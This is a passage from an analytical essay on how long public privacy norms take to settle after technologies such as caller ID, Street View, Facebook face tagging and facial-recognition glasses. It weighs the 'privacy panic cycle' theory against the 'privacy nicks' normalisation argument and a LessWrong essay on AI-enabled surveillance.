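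Other start and end dates are just as defensible. The shutdown came 10.4 years after the outcry of June 2011. Critics who mainly wanted Facebook to ask permission first got most of what they wanted after nearly nine years, when the feature became opt-in in 2019. People who only wanted to approve tags in advance could do so by July 2012.

The columns have to stay separate because legislators passed the Illinois law with fingerprint payments in mind, so its early date doesn't measure how fast they reacted to face tagging. The New York act, by contrast, came late and did not address the original complaint about strangers with cameras.

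Protest usually came quickly, and a company that controlled its own product could respond in days when it wanted to. The last column contains no numbers, so none of the five histories shows how long a settled norm takes to form.

### Why the histories mislead

People tend to remember disputes that ended. The Kodak camera is a popular example because the outcome is obvious and now looks a little comic. Writers who pick such examples will find that alarm always passes, because they rarely include disputes that are still going on or products that failed before anyone could get used to them.

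Leaving out unfinished cases also makes change look faster than it is. Suppose five products all launched in 2010 and that the disputes over them will last 2, 4, 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2026 a researcher can see only three endings:

average of the finished cases = (2 + 4 + 10) / 3 ≈ 5.3 years

average of all five = (2 + 4 + 10 + 20 + 40) / 5 = 15.2 years

The researcher can partly correct this by recording the other two as "at least 16 years". The median of the five is then 10 years, however long the last two take. But this works only if the five are a fair sample of all such disputes, and the four comparisons here are simply well-known ones.

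Historians also choose the end date after they know the outcome. In 2012, Street View in Germany looked like a clear case of rejection because public resistance had apparently stopped Google. After Google returned in July 2023, the same events looked like a long delay before acceptance. If Google had never returned, rejection would probably have become the standard reading, even if German opinion had been exactly the same.

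Technologies also change while people are getting used to them. Caller ID at first displayed only a number, but by 1990 a phone company in North Dakota was testing a version that displayed the caller's name. The News Feed of 2006 listed what friends had done, and Facebook later added advertisements and posts chosen by software. The camera that Newport's residents resented could not send a picture or recognise the people in it, so saying that society "got used to cameras" treats a film camera and a networked phone as the same product.

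### Does fear fade with use?

Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of ITIF, the think tank that defended Tag Suggestions in 2011, believe these histories follow a regular pattern. Their *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015) argues that privacy advocates make exaggerated claims, the media repeat them, and the fear subsides once people use the product. ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) sets out four stages. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people have the technology or worry about it. Advocates then start the "Rising Panic", fears subside as people use the product in "Deflating Fears", and most people no longer fear it in "Moving On".

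The camera fits the cycle loosely. News Feed fits it well, but went through it in three days rather than several years. Caller ID and Street View had no trusting beginning, since people objected before they could use either. Tag Suggestions had one, and panic followed, but the episode ended with the shutdown, by which time most users should have moved on according to the cycle.

Castro and McQuinn's argument deserves credit for making a prediction. ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016) noted that Americans accepted workplace cameras and store loyalty cards more readily than smart thermostats and monitoring by car insurers. It predicted that concern about the newer products would decline if Pew repeated the survey a few years later. As evidence that this happens, it compared older polls:

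| Practice | Earlier poll | Pew's later poll |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace cameras to catch theft | 15% agreed with them (2005) | 54% found them acceptable |
| Supermarket loyalty cards | 52% worried about the data collected (2004) | 32% found the exchange unacceptable |

ITIF admits that the methods differed, and the loyalty card questions hardly measure the same thing. A shopper can worry about how much a supermarket knows and still accept the discount. The scenarios also differed in more than the age of the technology. A camera at work is used to catch thieves in a place where employees expect supervision, while a thermostat sends out data about people in their own homes, so people might prefer the camera even if both were equally new.

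Better evidence on facial recognition suggests much smaller changes. General support in Morning Consult's polls was about the same in 2025 as in 2018, and comfort with face verification in Britain hardly rose while awareness of it spread to almost everyone. Licence plate cameras fit the theory even less well, because Flock had been selling them for years when most of the cancellations came, and people had become more familiar with the cameras but liked them less.

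A defender of the theory could reply that this was only a late flare-up. *Panic in privacy city*, from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, explains that the theory allows for "micro panics" during the decline. That is realistic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any new protest can count as a micro panic until someone specifies how large or long one can be.

The theory also assumes that warnings were wrong if the harms they predicted fail to appear. With caller ID, regulators required a blocking option, which protected some of the people critics had worried about. Castro and McQuinn write that "social norms dissuade many practices that are feasible but undesirable", and early alarm may help form such norms. If so, the warnings helped prevent the harms, and the absence of harm does not prove them wrong, just as a low number of fires does not prove that fire regulations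 were unnecessary.

Adam Thierer, a researcher who broadly agrees with ITIF, raised a different problem in the Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015). ITIF's report doesn't specify what harm would be serious enough to justify alarm, so the only way to tell a panic from a reasonable warning is to wait. According to ITIF, some speakers at the launch event also thought that government surveillance needed separate treatment, because customers can abandon a company's product. All four comparison cases involve companies, so they are a poor guide to police cameras.

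### Does fading fear prove anything?

Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger accept that people get used to surveillance and regard this as the danger. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) distinguishes "chops", which do serious and immediate harm, from "nicks", such as a camera doorbell, which seem tolerable one at a time. The paper argues that "privacy law permits whatever people can be conditioned to tolerate", because American law mostly responds to chops and decides what counts as one by looking at what people expect. Each nick lowers those expectations a little, so the next intrusion is judged by a lower standard.

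They describe two psychological routes. In the first, cameras become so ordinary that people stop thinking about them. In the second, people come to see surveillance as acceptable or even good because it is routine. Experiments by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe lend this some support. They found that people's idea of what is normal mixes how common a thing is with how good it is, so making a practice more common can make it seem more proper. People may also rationalise, as when a user who dislikes Facebook's data collection but cannot easily leave relieves the discomfort by deciding that privacy is overrated.

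The logical part of this argument is sound, because whether people still fear a practice is a different question from whether it harms them. Salmon gives the example of cars. Between the 1930s and the 1990s, Americans came to accept that roads belonged to drivers, although cars were killing more than 30,000 of them a year when he wrote. Americans may also have judged that cars were worth the risk, but the fact that they adapted can't settle that.

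The factual part is less certain, as Hartzog and colleagues partly concede. They write that it is still unclear whether the second kind of normalisation exists, how widespread it is and whether it carries over from one setting to another. The ideal studies would follow people for years. Hartzog and colleagues think lawmakers should act before the results arrive, because the damage may be done by then.

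Among the five cases, Street View fits their account best. Germans resisted the same kind of picture much less after living with similar technology for over a decade. Face tagging fits badly. They claim that "the trajectory of surveillance has never deviated from increased exposure", yet Facebook shut its system down after people had had nearly eleven years to get used to it. Surveillance as a whole may still have grown, but the shutdown shows that growth in one place does not guarantee tolerance in another. Jacobi and Jaeger's small comparison of 1993 and 2023 also counts against a steady erosion of expectations.

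The argument is stronger for courts. *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* describes how American judges sometimes treat a norm as permanently settled, which can preserve the prejudices of an earlier period. They also often decline to rule on a new technology until norms become clear. If norms take decades to settle, or never do, courts that wait leave companies and the police to shape them.

*Privacy Nicks* therefore recommends rules that do not depend on what people expect, including outright bans and limits on how companies design products. The table gives a practical reason to take this seriously, whatever one thinks of bans. It has no date for when opinion became stable in any of these cases, so legislators who wait for stable opinion cannot use them to estimate how long they would have to wait.

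### Do expectations follow what is possible?

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a 2026 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, takes a third view. It argues that people's sense of what is reasonable comes from experience, which depends on what they and others are able to do, so expectations will change as those options change. For example, the writer once thought it reasonable to phone someone without warning and to answer when the phone rang, but no longer does.

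The essay argues that falling costs will expand surveillance. Police could never afford to put an officer on every corner. Cameras are cheap enough for every shopkeeper, but until recently someone still had to watch the recordings. If AI can review phone records for pennies, it may make sense to look at a hundred times as many. Software that recognises faces and ways of walking could follow whole crowds through a city. The essay predicts that governments will first adopt such systems against terrorism and other grave threats, then use them for less serious purposes.

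Society can then respond in three ways. It can accept what it learns about people, as much of America has done with homosexuality. It can use that knowledge to exclude them. Or it can pretend not to know, as anti-discrimination law requires of an employer who can easily infer an applicant's race. The writer distrusts pretence but admits that many valued institutions depend on it.

Privacy expectations clearly depend partly on what technology can do. Hartzog and Selinger once thought that only a few companies could build databases of names and faces large enough to identify much of the population, and that those companies had little motive to exploit them. Within a few years Clearview, a small firm, had built one. But the table does not show expectations following capability at any regular pace. Google could photograph German streets throughout the twelve years in which it published hardly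 any new pictures. Facebook switched off its face recognition software in 2021, when it worked better than it had in 2010. For caller ID, phone companies had to build a way to withhold numbers that their equipment could easily transmit.

That blocking code, a form of the pretended ignorance distrusted in the essay, has lasted for about thirty years. Rules against looking things up can evidently survive even when the information is easy to get, at least where a company or a regulator controls the equipment.

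Some readers who replied to *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* made related objections. One called it "a bit inevitabilist". Another asked why access to information in one field should remove legal and cultural barriers in another. A third argued that some inefficiency in government limits the damage when it goes wrong. The writer does leave room for choice, for instance by proposing that people who misuse surveillance systems should be detected and punished. The prediction that the tools will spread is also more secure than the prediction that people will think this is right, because someone can learn to behave as if a camera is always watching and still believe that nobody should have put it there.

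### Recognition in glasses

The starting point for measuring how long norms take to change is unclear for glasses that identify strangers. Meta had not released its NameTag feature by the autumn of 2026, so an interval measured from release has not yet begun. But protests have come before launch, as they did with caller ID and Street View, and laws in Illinois and Texas already cover faceprints.

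Several things could bring a quick result. One company controls the best-known product and can change it fast, as Facebook did with News Feed. Being identified by a stranger is also easy to understand, and a single well-documented stalking case might turn opinion sharply. People could also become familiar with the glasses much faster than they did with cameras in Eastman's day. Smithsonian magazine reports that his company sold 1.2 million cameras in roughly its first seventeen years, while Meta and its partner reportedly sold over seven million pairs of glasses in 2025.

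Other conditions would slow the change in norms. The wearer benefits, but most of the harm falls on the person being looked at, so satisfied customers can't decide what is acceptable for everyone else. ITIF notes that seven in ten consumers said they would not use Google Glass because of privacy concerns. Camera glasses have since succeeded, but that is evidence about buyers, who are still a small minority of the people in any street. Passers-by may not notice that they have been identified, and people rarely enforce a rule when they can't see anyone breaking it. A feature that helps blind people recognise their friends could gain wide approval while the same software remains unacceptable when others use it. Opinion might then settle on several rules at different times.

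A rule like the one for caller ID would need a way for bystanders to block recognition. Phone companies could build caller ID blocking into the network because every call passed through it. Facial recognition has no shared network like this. Different firms make the glasses and the search services, so a person would have to register her face with each of them to block recognition.

### AI search of camera networks

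Cities and shops have already installed cameras whose footage AI could search. A software update may let the police look for a described person across all of them, without any visible change on the street. Tag Suggestions similarly computed faceprints from photographs people had posted for other reasons. This kind of unseen change makes a delay before protest more likely. Residents who accepted a camera in 2018 because nobody had time to watch the footage have not necessarily accepted the use of software that can search it in seconds.

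On the other hand, city councils can act quickly once they are paying attention, as they did in August 2026, when Flock cancellations surged. If councils also copy each other, as threshold models suggest, a few cancellations can lead to many more. Search logs and independent audits would speed up learning by showing how common abuse is.

No council votes on a network of privately owned cameras, and federal agencies answer to different people from those who see the cameras on their street. Most people approve of searching cameras for a missing child or a murderer, so each new success or scandal will probably change opinion about particular uses more than about the cameras themselves.

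### Why there is no single number

It is tempting to average the intervals anyway. Three of the cases have a clear change to a product after launch in response to complaints. Taking Facebook's shutdown as the change for face tagging gives:

(0.01 + 3.2 + 10.9) / 3 ≈ 4.7 years

Taking the tag controls of 2012 instead gives:

(0.01 + 3.2 + 1.6) / 3 ≈ 1.6 years

The average falls by two-thirds, though the history is the same. It would change again with a different starting date for caller ID. Lee says New Jersey first offered it in 1987, while the Los Angeles Times says it was available there from October 1988. Annual rates of change from surveys don't help either, because opinion on facial recognition has moved in both directions, and a rate measured over one period doesn't hold in the next.

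Suppose researchers agree to call a norm settled only after five years of stable survey answers. If a company releases glasses with facial recognition in 2027, the earliest the norm could count as settled is 2032, even if everyone makes up their mind on the first day. Meeting that date would require a survey that began before the launch, and none of the five technologies in the table seems to have had one.
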